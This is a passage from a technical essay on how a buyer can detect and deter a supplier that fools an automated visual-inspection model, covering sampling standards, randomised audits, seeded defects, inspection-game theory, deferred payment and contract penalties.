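A cautious supplier might fool the model only part of the time. If the model still catches 80% of defects, ten get through per lot, and the combined audit finds an average of two. The alarm goes off only about a third of the time, but the supplier has to escape detection every two weeks, and its chance of doing so for six months is about 1%. Even if re-inspection caught only 80% of the defects in the sample, the combined audit would detect the original fooled model about 95% of the time.

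The number of rejected parts also falls, from about 48 per lot to ten, and the buyer can see this without re-inspecting anything. The drop could mean that the supplier improved its process or that someone fooled the model. The audit distinguishes the two explanations, because accepted parts get better if the process has improved and worse if someone has fooled the model.

### Acceptance-sampling standards

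Buyers have used standard rules to sample lots for decades. The US government issued Military Standard 105D in 1963. According to NIST, the American National Standards Institute adopted it as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes as ISO 2859 in 1974. The basic tables have stayed the same.

The current edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), replaces the 1999 edition. The American Society for Quality (ASQ, 2018) lists the 2003 text of Z1.4, reaffirmed in 2018, as current. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026) mentions plans to revise Z1.4 now that the ISO revision is done.

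In these standards, the buyer chooses an *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), the worst average quality it will tolerate over a series of lots. Tables then give the sample size and the number of defects allowed in the sample. For a lot of 5,000 parts at the usual inspection level, the long-standing tables give a sample size of 200, with up to three defects allowed at an AQL of 0.65%.

A buyer can't simply apply that plan to parts that an inspection camera has already accepted. In the worked example, 0.80% of the parts the fooled model accepts are defective, so a sample of 200 would contain three defects or fewer, and the lot would pass, about 92% of the time. The AQL of 0.65% is too loose here. It may be sensible for parts that nobody has inspected, but it is 13 times the share of defects that a working model would leave behind.

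*Zero-acceptance plans* allow no defects in the sample. The best-known source of such plans is the US military standard *MIL-STD-1916*, and the standards body ASTM publishes a current version that drops AQLs. Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* explains that the Defense Department wanted no more than about 1 to 100 defective parts per million and considered a single defect in a sample inconsistent with that goal.

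A zero-acceptance plan is easy to explain to a supplier, and it doesn't imply that some defects are acceptable. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 parts per million are defective, the buyer would have to inspect nearly 30,000 parts and find no defects. In the worked example, a zero-acceptance plan with a sample of 200 parts would also return one ordinary lot in ten. That may be reasonable for a safety-critical part, but combining five lots is probably better for a cosmetic one.

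All these plans need some adjustment for the more expensive audit methods. According to a 2018 ASTM edition, the plans based on *MIL-STD-1916* aren't intended for destructive tests, and the contract should specify the sampling for those. ISO has a separate part of the standard for buyers who receive only a single lot. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995) reproduces the 1992 version of that part. Under its plans, a lot with the worst tolerable quality usually has less than a 10% chance of being accepted.

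### Rules that relax after good lots

The standards also change how strictly a buyer inspects, depending on recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* sets out the classic version:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two of five consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened | Normal | Five consecutive lots pass |
| Normal | Reduced | Ten consecutive lots pass |
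| Reduced | Normal | One lot fails |
| Tightened | Stop inspecting and fix the cause | Five consecutive lots stay on tightened inspection |

The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds *skip-lot* inspection, in which the buyer accepts some lots without sampling them. In the final draft, ISO (2025) allows this after ten consecutive lots have met the criteria. The buyer then inspects two lots in five, chosen at random. ISO restricts the option to producers with a satisfactory quality system.

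These rules are a sensible reward for an honest supplier. They save the buyer work and put what ISO calls "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier to keep quality up. But they assume that quality changes for reasons unrelated to the inspection. A supplier that knows the rules can send ten good lots and then start cheating. In the worked example, auditing 200 parts from every lot gives an 80% chance of finding a defect in a fooled lot. If each lot has only a 40% chance of being audited, the chance of finding a defect in a fooled lot falls to 32%. The chance of getting five fooled lots through without a finding rises from about 0.03% to about 15%.

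A worse mistake would be to use the inspection model's own results to decide when to switch between audit levels. A supplier that fooled the model would have fewer rejects, and the buyer would then check its parts less. Only audit results should count towards relaxing the audit. The buyer should also exclude from that count any lots that the supplier has sorted and sent back, as ASTM does in an older version of the military rules.

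A buyer can keep some of the savings without becoming predictable. It can announce that good results will reduce the average amount of auditing, without saying when or by how much, and still audit a few parts from every lot. How much it can safely reduce auditing depends partly on the penalties in the contract.

### Choosing the parts

The supplier may be able to predict which parts the buyer will examine, as well as which lots. Suppose an auditor samples 200 parts from a lot of 5,000 by taking every 25th part, starting with the first. A supplier that has noticed this habit can put all its bad parts in other positions, and the chance of finding one drops from 80% to zero. An auditor who reaches into a box tends to take parts from the top, which is just as easy to exploit.

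The buyer should choose the sample at random, and only after the supplier has handed over the lot. At the buyer's dock, the buyer needs a list of serial numbers and a random-number generator. If the sampling happens at the supplier's plant, the supplier should first send the list of accepted parts and seal the boxes, because its staff could otherwise swap or rework the chosen parts before the auditor collects them.

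A supplier might suspect that the buyer is deliberately picking bad parts for the sample to get a lower price. To prevent disputes, the two sides can agree to start the random-number generator from a public number that neither controls, such as a lottery result drawn after the lot arrives. Either side can then repeat the selection and check that it matches.

The auditors shouldn't know the model's score or see its heatmap, since a low score could persuade them that a doubtful part is fine.

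### Watching the anomaly scores

Parts that only just pass deserve extra attention. A supplier that works by trial and error has little reason to keep altering a part once it passes, so many of its parts may score just below the rejection threshold. Defective parts that inspection misses without any tampering also tend to score there.

If the threshold in the worked lot is 0.35, a working model gives about 250 accepted parts a score between 0.30 and 0.35, and two of them are defective on average. With the fooled model, 30 of the 40 escapes score in this range, which now holds about 280 parts. The buyer re-inspects 100 parts from this range and 100 from the rest of the accepted parts. If it raises the alarm at four or more defective parts in the first group, it needs one lot instead of five to detect the fooled model more than 99% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of lots.

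This works only if the supplier's parts score near the threshold. A supplier with the model file could push the scores much lower. If all 40 escapes score below 0.30, the audit can find them only among the other 100 parts, and the chance of finding at least one is 57%, compared with 80% for a plain random sample of 200. A buyer should therefore never choose all the parts for an audit by their doubtful scores.

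To estimate the overall share of defects from such a sample, the buyer needs to weight each group by its share of all accepted parts. Suppose 11 of the 100 sampled parts near the threshold are defective and none of the other 100 are. Only about 5.6% of accepted parts score near the threshold, so the estimate is 0.056 × 11% ≈ 0.6%. Dividing 11 by 200 would give 5.5%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents parts near the threshold.

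The scores can help detect an attack even without re-inspection. In the example, the number of parts just below the threshold rises from 250 to 280 per lot. Chance alone moves that number by about 15, so one lot is weak evidence. Over five lots, the excess is 150 and the chance variation is about 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation. An unusual group of very low scores is also worth investigating, because an attack can push a defective part's score below the range of ordinary good parts.

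An ageing lamp can also shift the scores, so a change in their distribution is a reason to audit more parts, but it isn't evidence against the supplier.

### Planting known defects

The buyer can also mix known defective parts in with the supplier's and check whether the inspection rejects them. Because all of these seeded parts are defective, even a few are informative. If a model catches 95% of defects, the chance that it misses four or more of 20 seeded parts is less than 2%. If someone raised the threshold so far that the model caught only 20% of defects, it would almost certainly miss far more than four.

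Seeded parts reveal a problem with the camera, lamps, threshold or gate, but not an alteration that the supplier makes to its own parts. The seeded parts lack the alteration, so the model would still reject the buyer's 20 parts while accepting the supplier's altered ones. Seeding is therefore most useful at the supplier's plant, where its staff can reach the equipment, but it can't replace the random audit at any site.

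Staff at the supplier's plant may also learn to recognise the seeded parts. The buyer should use parts with real defects from earlier deliveries, include some that are only just unacceptable, and replace the parts regularly. A visiting inspector can mix them in so that nobody at the plant knows which they are. As with altered test samples, each needs a hidden permanent number, and someone has to make sure they all come back.

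The buyer can also add known defects to the audit sample to measure the audit's sensitivity, s. People tend to miss more defects when defects are rare, and when the model is working, an auditor would find only about one defect in 2,000 accepted parts. Adding five to each sample of 200 keeps the auditor alert and provides a running estimate of s. They should be the kind of defects that get past the model, for the reason given earlier.

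After six lots, the buyer has results for 30 seeded defects. If the auditor found 27, the best estimate of the sensitivity is 90%, but with so few parts it could be as low as 76%. A cautious buyer would use the lower figure, which raises the sample size at p = 1% from 332 to 393.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that more defects are probably getting through, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the supplier has fooled the model in 20 out of every 1,000 groups of five lots. For those 1,000 groups, the combined audit raises about 20 correct alarms and 15 false ones. An alarm therefore has only about a 57% chance of being right, which isn't enough to accuse anyone.

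The buyer should first stop using parts from the affected lots and from any lots that have arrived since. A second person, or preferably a second method, should then confirm that the parts judged defective really are. Next, the buyer can draw another 1,000 parts from the same lots. If it again finds three or more defects, a false alarm is very unlikely.

The other checks can then help to narrow down the cause:

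| Rejects by the model | Seeded defects | Audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than usual | Rejected as usual | No more defects than usual | The supplier's process has improved |
| Fewer than usual | Often accepted | More defects | Someone or something has changed the camera, lamps, threshold or gate |
| Fewer than usual | Rejected as usual | More defects | The supplier alters parts, or removes the defects that the model would catch |
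| As many as usual | Rejected as usual | More defects | A new kind of defect, or altered parts alongside a few that the supplier expects to fail |

To check for an alteration, the buyer can photograph an escaped part in the inspection station, clean it and photograph it again. If the score rises from 0.30 to 0.60, something on the surface was lowering it. The supplier may say this was a residue from production, so the buyer should repeat the test on good parts from the same lot. A residue found on every part probably does come from production, but that explanation is much less plausible if only the defective parts have it.

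The escaped parts are the main evidence, so the buyer should keep them. Returning them with the rest of the lot would show the supplier which ones the buyer had caught. For the same reason, the buyer can wait until it has finished testing to describe its findings, as long as it immediately warns the supplier about any danger to other customers.

The buyer can also use the audit to estimate the number of escapes. If 8 of the 1,000 sampled parts are defective, the five lots probably contained about 200 escapes among their 24,950 accepted parts. Since the model rejected only about 50 defective parts from these lots, its escape rate was about 80%. To find the remaining escapes, the buyer has to check the other 23,950 parts by the independent method. At one minute each, that would take about 400 hours and cost roughly $10,000 to $13,600 at the wages in Lumafield's survey. A CT scanner that really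 took ten seconds per part would need about 67 hours.

Retraining or replacing the model may also be necessary, but the buyer shouldn't relax the audit until the new model has a record of its own. For resuming deliveries, the buyer can reasonably follow *MIL-STD-1916*, which lets it refuse further parts until the supplier has removed the cause and then restarts sampling at the tightened level. Returning to normal inspection requires five consecutive accepted lots and a corrected cause. Correcting the cause matters most when the supplier is dishonest, because such a supplier can easily produce five good lots while the buyer is watching.

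## Making cheating unprofitable through audits, penalties and payment terms

Catching a bad lot deters a supplier only if being caught costs it more than cheating earns. That depends on three things the contract can set: how often the buyer audits, what the supplier loses when an audit finds a problem, and when the buyer pays.

### How often the buyer has to audit

Let g be the supplier's gain from cheating on a lot if nobody detects it, F its loss if somebody does, and q the probability of detection. Both amounts are relative to delivering an honest lot. On average, cheating earns

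(1 − q)g − qF,

which is negative when

q > g / (g + F).

With a gain of $20,000 and a loss of $180,000, q has to exceed 20,000 / 200,000 = 10%. An audit can also miss a bad lot. In the earlier worked lot, it exposed a fooled model 80% of the time, so the buyer has to audit more than 10% / 0.8 = 12.5% of lots. The smaller the loss, the more lots the buyer has to audit:

| Supplier's loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Share of lots to audit |
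|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 10% | 12.5% |
| $60,000 | 25% | 31.25% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 62.5% |
| $5,000 | 80% | 100% |

If the supplier has less than $5,000 to lose, cheating pays even when the buyer audits every lot.

The same condition applies to a supplier that cheats on every lot until the buyer catches it. If each lot has a 10% chance of detection, the supplier gets away with nine lots on average, gaining $180,000, and then loses $180,000 when it is caught.

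A supplier's loss from being caught can shrink over the life of a contract, because much of it is usually future business. Suppose $150,000 of the $180,000 is profit on orders still to come. By the last delivery, the supplier has only $30,000 left to lose, and the share of lots the buyer must audit to deter cheating has risen from 12.5% to 50%. A buyer should therefore audit more towards the end of a contract, or decide on renewal only after the last lots have passed.

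The 80% detection rate also has to hold for the supplier's best method of cheating. If inspectors with magnifiers recognise only 5% of lots with well-filled cracks, the buyer would have to audit 200% of lots, which is impossible. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a model that addresses this problem, in which the inspector decides how many false alarms are acceptable, then chooses the test that performs best against whichever violation is hardest for it to detect.

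### Why a buyer may stop auditing

If the supplier is honest, every audit costs money and finds nothing, so the buyer is tempted to stop auditing. Once the audits stop, the supplier is tempted to cheat. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) says researchers introduced these games in the early 1960s to study how the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor arms control agreements. Later researchers applied them to tax, pollution and quality control in supply chains.

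In Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang's version, an undetected violation costs the inspector as much as it earns the violator, and the inspector keeps any fine. With the figures above and an invented cost of $4,000 per audit, the average results for one lot are:

| | Buyer audits | Buyer doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier cheats | Supplier −$140,000, buyer +$136,000 | Supplier +$20,000, buyer −$20,000 |
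| Supplier is honest | Supplier $0, buyer −$4,000 | Supplier $0, buyer $0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice, so the only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. Let a be the probability that the buyer audits, p the probability that the supplier cheats, λ the 80% chance that an audit catches a bad lot, and c the cost of an audit.

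The supplier is indifferent when the gain from cheating equals the expected loss of that gain plus the penalty, g = aλ(g + F). This gives

a = g / [λ(g + F)] = 20,000 / 160,000 = 12.5%.

The buyer is indifferent when an audit costs as much as it recovers on average, c = pλ(g + F). This gives

p = c / [λ(g + F)] = 4,000 / 160,000 = 2.5%.

The buyer's audit rate thus depends on how tempted the supplier is to cheat, and the supplier cheats more or less often depending on what an audit costs the buyer. Real suppliers don't decide at random whether to cheat, but the 2.5% can also stand for the share of suppliers that cheat. Kolokoltsov and colleagues use this reading in a second model, where firms copy whatever seems to be working for others.

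A larger penalty has a surprising effect here. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that it changes how often the authorities enforce a law but not how often people break it. The argument holds if the inspector doesn't receive the penalty. Suppose the supplier's $180,000 is lost business, which does the buyer no good. An audit that catches a bad lot then saves the buyer only the $20,000 of harm, so the buyer is indifferent when c = pλg, or

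p = 4,000 / 16,000 = 25%.

The penalty F doesn't appear in this formula. Raising F makes cheating riskier at first, but the buyer then audits less, and the supplier ends up cheating as often as before. When the buyer receives the penalty, as in the table, a bigger penalty makes audits more rewarding and so reduces cheating.

### Announcing the audit rate in advance

The buyer can escape this result by committing to an audit rate before the supplier decides what to do, and sticking to it even when the audits find nothing. Assume again that the buyer doesn't receive the penalty:

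| | Penalty of $20,000 | Penalty of $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lots audited, with or without commitment | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of lots cheated on, without commitment | 25% | 25% |
| Buyer's average cost per lot, without commitment | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of lots cheated on, with commitment | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's average cost per lot, with commitment | $2,500 | $500 |

The buyer audits just as often with or without commitment, but the larger penalty saves it nothing unless it commits. If the buyer does receive the penalty, its average cost at the larger penalty is $500 with or without commitment, because the penalty income offsets the losses from bad lots. Commitment still helps if a caught lot causes problems that the penalty doesn't cover, such as a stopped assembly line.

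Melvin Dresher devised a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the inspections. Michael Maschler worked out the advantage of commitment in this game in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the game to several violations with different rewards, assuming that an inspection always detects a violation in progress and that the game ends on detection.

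Suppose a buyer can do two audits over ten lots, and the penalty is nine times the gain, as in the $180,000 example. By von Stengel's formula, the buyer should audit the first lot with a probability of 18/216, or about 8.3%. This is below the 10% needed for a single lot under perfect detection, because the supplier can also stay honest for now and wait for the buyer to run out of audits.

Von Stengel shows that if the buyer commits to this schedule, the supplier behaves as long as any audits remain and cheats once they're gone. In the example, there is a one in six chance that both audits are used up before the last lot. A supplier that cheats on every lot after the audits run out gets away with cheating on 0.56 lots on average, worth about $11,000.

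A buyer should therefore avoid a fixed quota that the supplier can count down. If each lot is drawn independently with the same probability, there is no period at the end when the supplier can cheat safely, though the buyer's budget becomes less predictable. Von Stengel suggests extending his model to include an agreed overall frequency and a public randomisation device. The lottery number described earlier for choosing parts could be that device, since it lets the supplier verify that the buyer is keeping to the agreed frequency.

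At an audit rate of exactly 12.5%, the supplier has nothing to gain or lose by cheating. Von Stengel reasons that it will comply, because otherwise the buyer could raise the rate very slightly so that cheating loses money. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the more cautious assumption that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the auditor. There may then be no best rate, since the auditor can always save a little by moving closer to the threshold without reaching it. In practice, the buyer can leave a margin by auditing 15% of lots instead of 12.5%, which costs $100 more per lot.

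Das and colleagues study people who overstate their claims to benefits or credit, but as in a buyer's setting, the auditor commits first. They prove that under this condition, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditor worse off. They give two examples of real penalties. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the turnover from the export. If the whole turnover were profit, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter the offense at the lowest fine, and a 10% chance at the highest. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus up to $100, so for a $5 toll and the maximum fee, a detection probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%, would be enough.

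In their model, an auditor that adjusts its audits after seeing the claims does no better than one that sets them in advance. That result depends on having many applicants, none of whom can shift the overall pattern, so it doesn't justify ignoring a sudden fall in rejects when a buyer has one large supplier. The buyer can announce a minimum audit rate and keep the right to audit more.

### Paying later instead of inspecting

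A buyer can also hold back payment until customers have had time to find defects. *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares this approach, called *deferred payment*, with inspection in a model where a supplier can secretly cut corners. With deferred payment, the buyer pays after a set period if customers have discovered no adulteration, whereas with inspection the buyer pays as soon as the product passes.

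They find that deferred payment can deter adulteration completely but inspection can't. This may be because, as in the inspection game, a buyer that has deterred all cheating has no reason to pay for inspections. With deferred payment, customers discover defects by using the product, so the buyer doesn't have to pay anyone to look.

Suppose a lot's price is $100,000 and cheating saves the supplier $20,000. If the buyer withholds the full price, cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. If customers expose 5% of the still-undiscovered bad lots each month, that chance is 18.5% after four months and 22.6% after five, so the buyer has to wait five months before paying.

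The wait also costs money. A supplier that borrows at 1% a month pays about $5,000 in interest on each lot and will probably add this to its price. If the buyer earns 0.5% a month on the money it holds, it recovers $2,500, so the net cost is $2,500. That is five times the $500 for committed audits in the earlier example, but the two would cost the same if an audit cost $20,000 instead of $4,000.

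Discovery is often much slower. If customers expose only 1% of bad lots a month, the wait is 23 months and the interest exceeds the $20,000 at stake. Deferred payment therefore works better for a badly printed logo, which customers see immediately, than for a hidden crack. It's also a poor choice for a bracket that could injure someone, since customers might discover the defect through an injury. Babich and Tang similarly conclude that deferred payment is preferable when the incentive to adulterate or the consequences are small. The choice between deferred payment and inspection also depends on the cost and accuracy of inspection, the buyer's liability and the difference between the two firms' borrowing costs.

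Babich and Tang found that combining deferred payment with inspection was redundant, because one of them alone always did as well. Rui and Lai (2015), in *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk*, found cases where the two complement each other. Their model lets the buyer choose how much to order and allows more general patterns of discovery over time, and both assumptions affect the results. Deferred payment generally leads the buyer to order less than would be ideal if the supplier couldn't cheat, while inspection leads the buyer to order at least that ideal amount. The buyer may do best to defer all or only part of the payment, depending on how strongly the supplier is tempted to cheat and how fast information arrives.

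Rui and Lai's result is probably the better guide for physical parts, because one lot can have some defects that customers notice much sooner than others. They might report most bad prints within a month but no filled cracks for years. A buyer could hold back part of the price for a few months to guard against bad prints, and X-ray a sample to look for filled cracks.

Deferred payment also requires the buyer to trace a defect to the right supplier, which is hard when two suppliers make the same part and the buyer mixes their deliveries. *Managing suppliers' product adulteration behavior via blockchain+deferred payment strategy* (2026) considers adding a blockchain, a shared record that participants can't secretly change. In its model, buyers are more inclined to pay for one when the supplier has a strong motive to adulterate, or when customers are unlikely to notice that both suppliers are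 adulterating. A permanent serial number on each part would often make parts traceable more cheaply.

### When more auditing leads to more hiding

Besides choosing whether to cheat, a supplier can spend money to keep an audit from finding problems. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that more auditing can then lead the supplier to put more effort into hiding problems and less into preventing them.

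Take a supplier that will lose $100,000 if an audit catches it. Without any precautions, every audit would catch it. It can improve its process for $2,000 per lot, which halves the chance of being caught, or spend $7,000 on concealment, which cuts the chance by 90%. These are its average costs per lot, with invented figures:

| What the supplier does | 5% of lots audited | 20% of lots audited |
|---|---|---|
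| Nothing | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Improves the process | $4,500 | $12,000 |
| Conceals the defects | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| Both | $9,250 | $10,000 |

The supplier does best by improving its process when the buyer audits 5% of lots, but at 20% its cheapest option is to hide defects. With its defects well hidden, the supplier no longer has enough reason to prevent them, so the parts are worse than they were with fewer audits.

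The published version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* lists other sensible measures that can backfire in the same way: publicising bad audit reports, lending the supplier money, and penalising it for causing harm or trying to deceive the auditor. Conversely, cutting the supplier's profit margin can make it take more care, because it has less to protect by hiding problems. In the example, halving the loss to $50,000 at the 20% audit rate lowers the cost of improving the process to $7,000 and the cost of concealment to $8,000, so the supplier goes back to improving the process.

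That seems to contradict the deterrence condition, under which a supplier with more to lose needs fewer audits. Which one applies depends on how well the supplier can hide its problems. As a rule of thumb, auditing will backfire if hiding is likely to succeed, though Plambeck and Taylor's exact condition concerns how quickly hiding becomes more expensive as the supplier does more of it.

The researchers had factory fires, pollution and injured workers in mind. Newswise, describing an early version of the research, mentions hidden wastewater pipes, software that produces two sets of records, and employees whom managers coach or intimidate. Parts suppliers face the same choice between prevention and concealment. A supplier of stamped brackets can sharpen its die to prevent burrs, or treat the brackets to hide them.

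The buyer is better placed when auditing parts, though, because it keeps them after delivery and can clean them, cut them open or X-ray them months later. An auditor visiting a factory leaves after a day, and the supplier keeps control of the evidence. If the buyer in the example switched to a method that concealment evaded only 20% of the time, concealment would cost the supplier $7,000 + 0.8 × $20,000 = $23,000, more than doing nothing. The buyer should therefore make sure the audit method is independent before auditing more often. Audits at the supplier's plant that rely on its staff and records would risk the effect that Plambeck and Taylor describe.

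Buyers can also make it cheaper for a supplier to report a problem than to hide it. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) studies a case where a problem arises at a random moment and only the supplier knows about it. In this case, the buyer does best by combining random audits with an offer to pay part of the repair cost if the supplier reports the problem. The supplier's share should never exceed what it would cost to evade the audit. If a repair costs $10,000 and hiding the problem costs $7,000, the buyer has to contribute at least $3,000.

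When hiding a problem works perfectly, the buyer's best policy runs in cycles. The supplier's share of the repair cost rises over time until it reaches the cost of hiding. The buyer then audits after a random delay and, if the audit finds nothing, resets the share to its lowest level. Audits on fixed dates are best only when hiding is unreliable and fairly expensive, and the supplier can't afford the repair alone.

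In this model, problems arise by chance, but a real parts supplier can cause more of them by neglecting its machines. A buyer who helps pay for every repair makes that neglect cheaper. The buyer could limit its contribution to a few lots a year. It could also follow the example of Levi's, which, according to Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, ends its contract with a supplier that conceals a failure but works on a solution with one that discloses it.

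### Who chooses and pays the inspector

All these calculations assume that the auditor reports what it finds. An independent inspection firm may not do so if the supplier chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a large two-year field experiment that tested whether changing this arrangement makes a difference in environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

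The trial included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, while 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
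- An independent agency returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. This reduction matters most for a buyer, because the plants changed their behaviour even though the new rules changed only the auditors' incentives.

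The experiment tested the rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A buyer who copies only the random assignment may not get the full effect. Emissions can change between two visits, which makes it hard to blame an auditor for one wrong reading. With parts, a second inspector can use a permanent number to find and measure the same one, so repeat checks should work at least as well as they do for pollution.

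A buyer could keep a list of approved inspection firms, assign one to each lot at random and pay it a flat fee directly, recovering the cost through the price of the parts. The buyer can then use the deterrence condition to work out how many of the firm's lots to recheck. If passing a bad lot earns the firm $500 in goodwill from the supplier, and losing its place on the list costs it $10,000, the probability of detection has to exceed 500 / 10,500 = 4.8%. If repeat checks catch 80% of false reports, the buyer has to recheck about 6% of the firm's lots.

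### What to put in the contract

Most of the terms that follow from this work by changing one of the quantities in the deterrence condition:

| Contract term | How it discourages cheating |
|---|---|
| A minimum audit rate, with lots drawn by a public random number | The supplier can verify that the buyer keeps auditing |
| Auditors whom the buyer chooses and pays a flat fee | The supplier can't influence the result by choosing the firm |
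| Part of the price held back for an agreed period | The supplier has more to lose, and the buyer already holds the money |
| A right to re-inspect earlier lots and recover their price | Long-running fraud earns less |
| A lower charge for defects that the supplier reports itself | Reporting becomes cheaper than hiding |
| A fixed charge for a confirmed excess of defects, and a larger one for proven alteration | Some penalty applies even without proof of intent |

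The right to reopen earlier lots can greatly reduce a supplier's profit from cheating. Suppose the buyer audits too rarely and detects only 5% of bad lots. A supplier that cheats until it's caught gets away with 19 lots on average, gaining $380,000 before it loses $180,000, for a net profit of $200,000. If detection also costs it the gains from all earlier lots, its best plan is to stop cheating after about ten lots, which earns it only $47,500 on average. Even the first bad lot is still profitable on average, so this right can't replace an adequate audit rate. The buyer also has to keep samples from each lot, since it can't re-inspect parts it has already built into products.

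**Bankruptcy.** A supplier can't lose more than it owns. If a company with $20,000 in assets and no future orders signs a contract with a $180,000 penalty, its real loss is $20,000 and the buyer has to audit 62.5% of lots. AOG Technics did far more damage with its forged certificates than it had earned from the parts. Holding back payment helps because the buyer doesn't have to collect anything. A bank guarantee has a similar effect, though the supplier has to pay for it. A small supplier may not be able to afford either, in which case the buyer has to audit more or order less at a time. Courts in many countries can also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the buyer's interests, so a lawyer should check the figure.

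**Proof of intent.** If the $180,000 penalty applies only to proven cheating, and the buyer can prove one detected case in four, a nominal 80% detection rate is really 20%. The buyer then has to audit half of all lots. Adding a charge of $20,000 for any confirmed excess of defects, whatever the cause, raises the average loss to

0.25 × $180,000 + 0.75 × $20,000 = $60,000,

and lowers the audit share to 31.25%. A charge that doesn't depend on intent also spares the buyer from accusing a supplier on weak evidence. It should be small enough for an honest supplier to survive a bad month.

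An audit that flags a lot at the first defect will also flag one ordinary lot in ten, even if the supplier is honest. If every flag triggered the $180,000 penalty, an honest supplier with 12.5% of its lots audited would lose an average of $2,250 per lot. It would have to raise its price or turn down the contract, and the suppliers most willing to sign might be those that expect to recover the money by cheating. Such penalties also weaken deterrence because honest suppliers can be penalized too, so the buyer would have to audit about 14% of lots, rather than 12.5%, to deter cheating.

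The contract can avoid most of this by requiring a follow-up sample of 1,000 parts, like the one described earlier, before any penalty applies. If the buyer charges the penalty only when at least three of those parts are defective, an honest supplier would pay it on about 1.5% of the lots that raise an alarm, and its average loss would fall to roughly $30 per lot. The supplier should also be allowed to attend the second inspection and have its own laboratory examine the defective parts, under the buyer's supervision so that nobody can clean or swap them.
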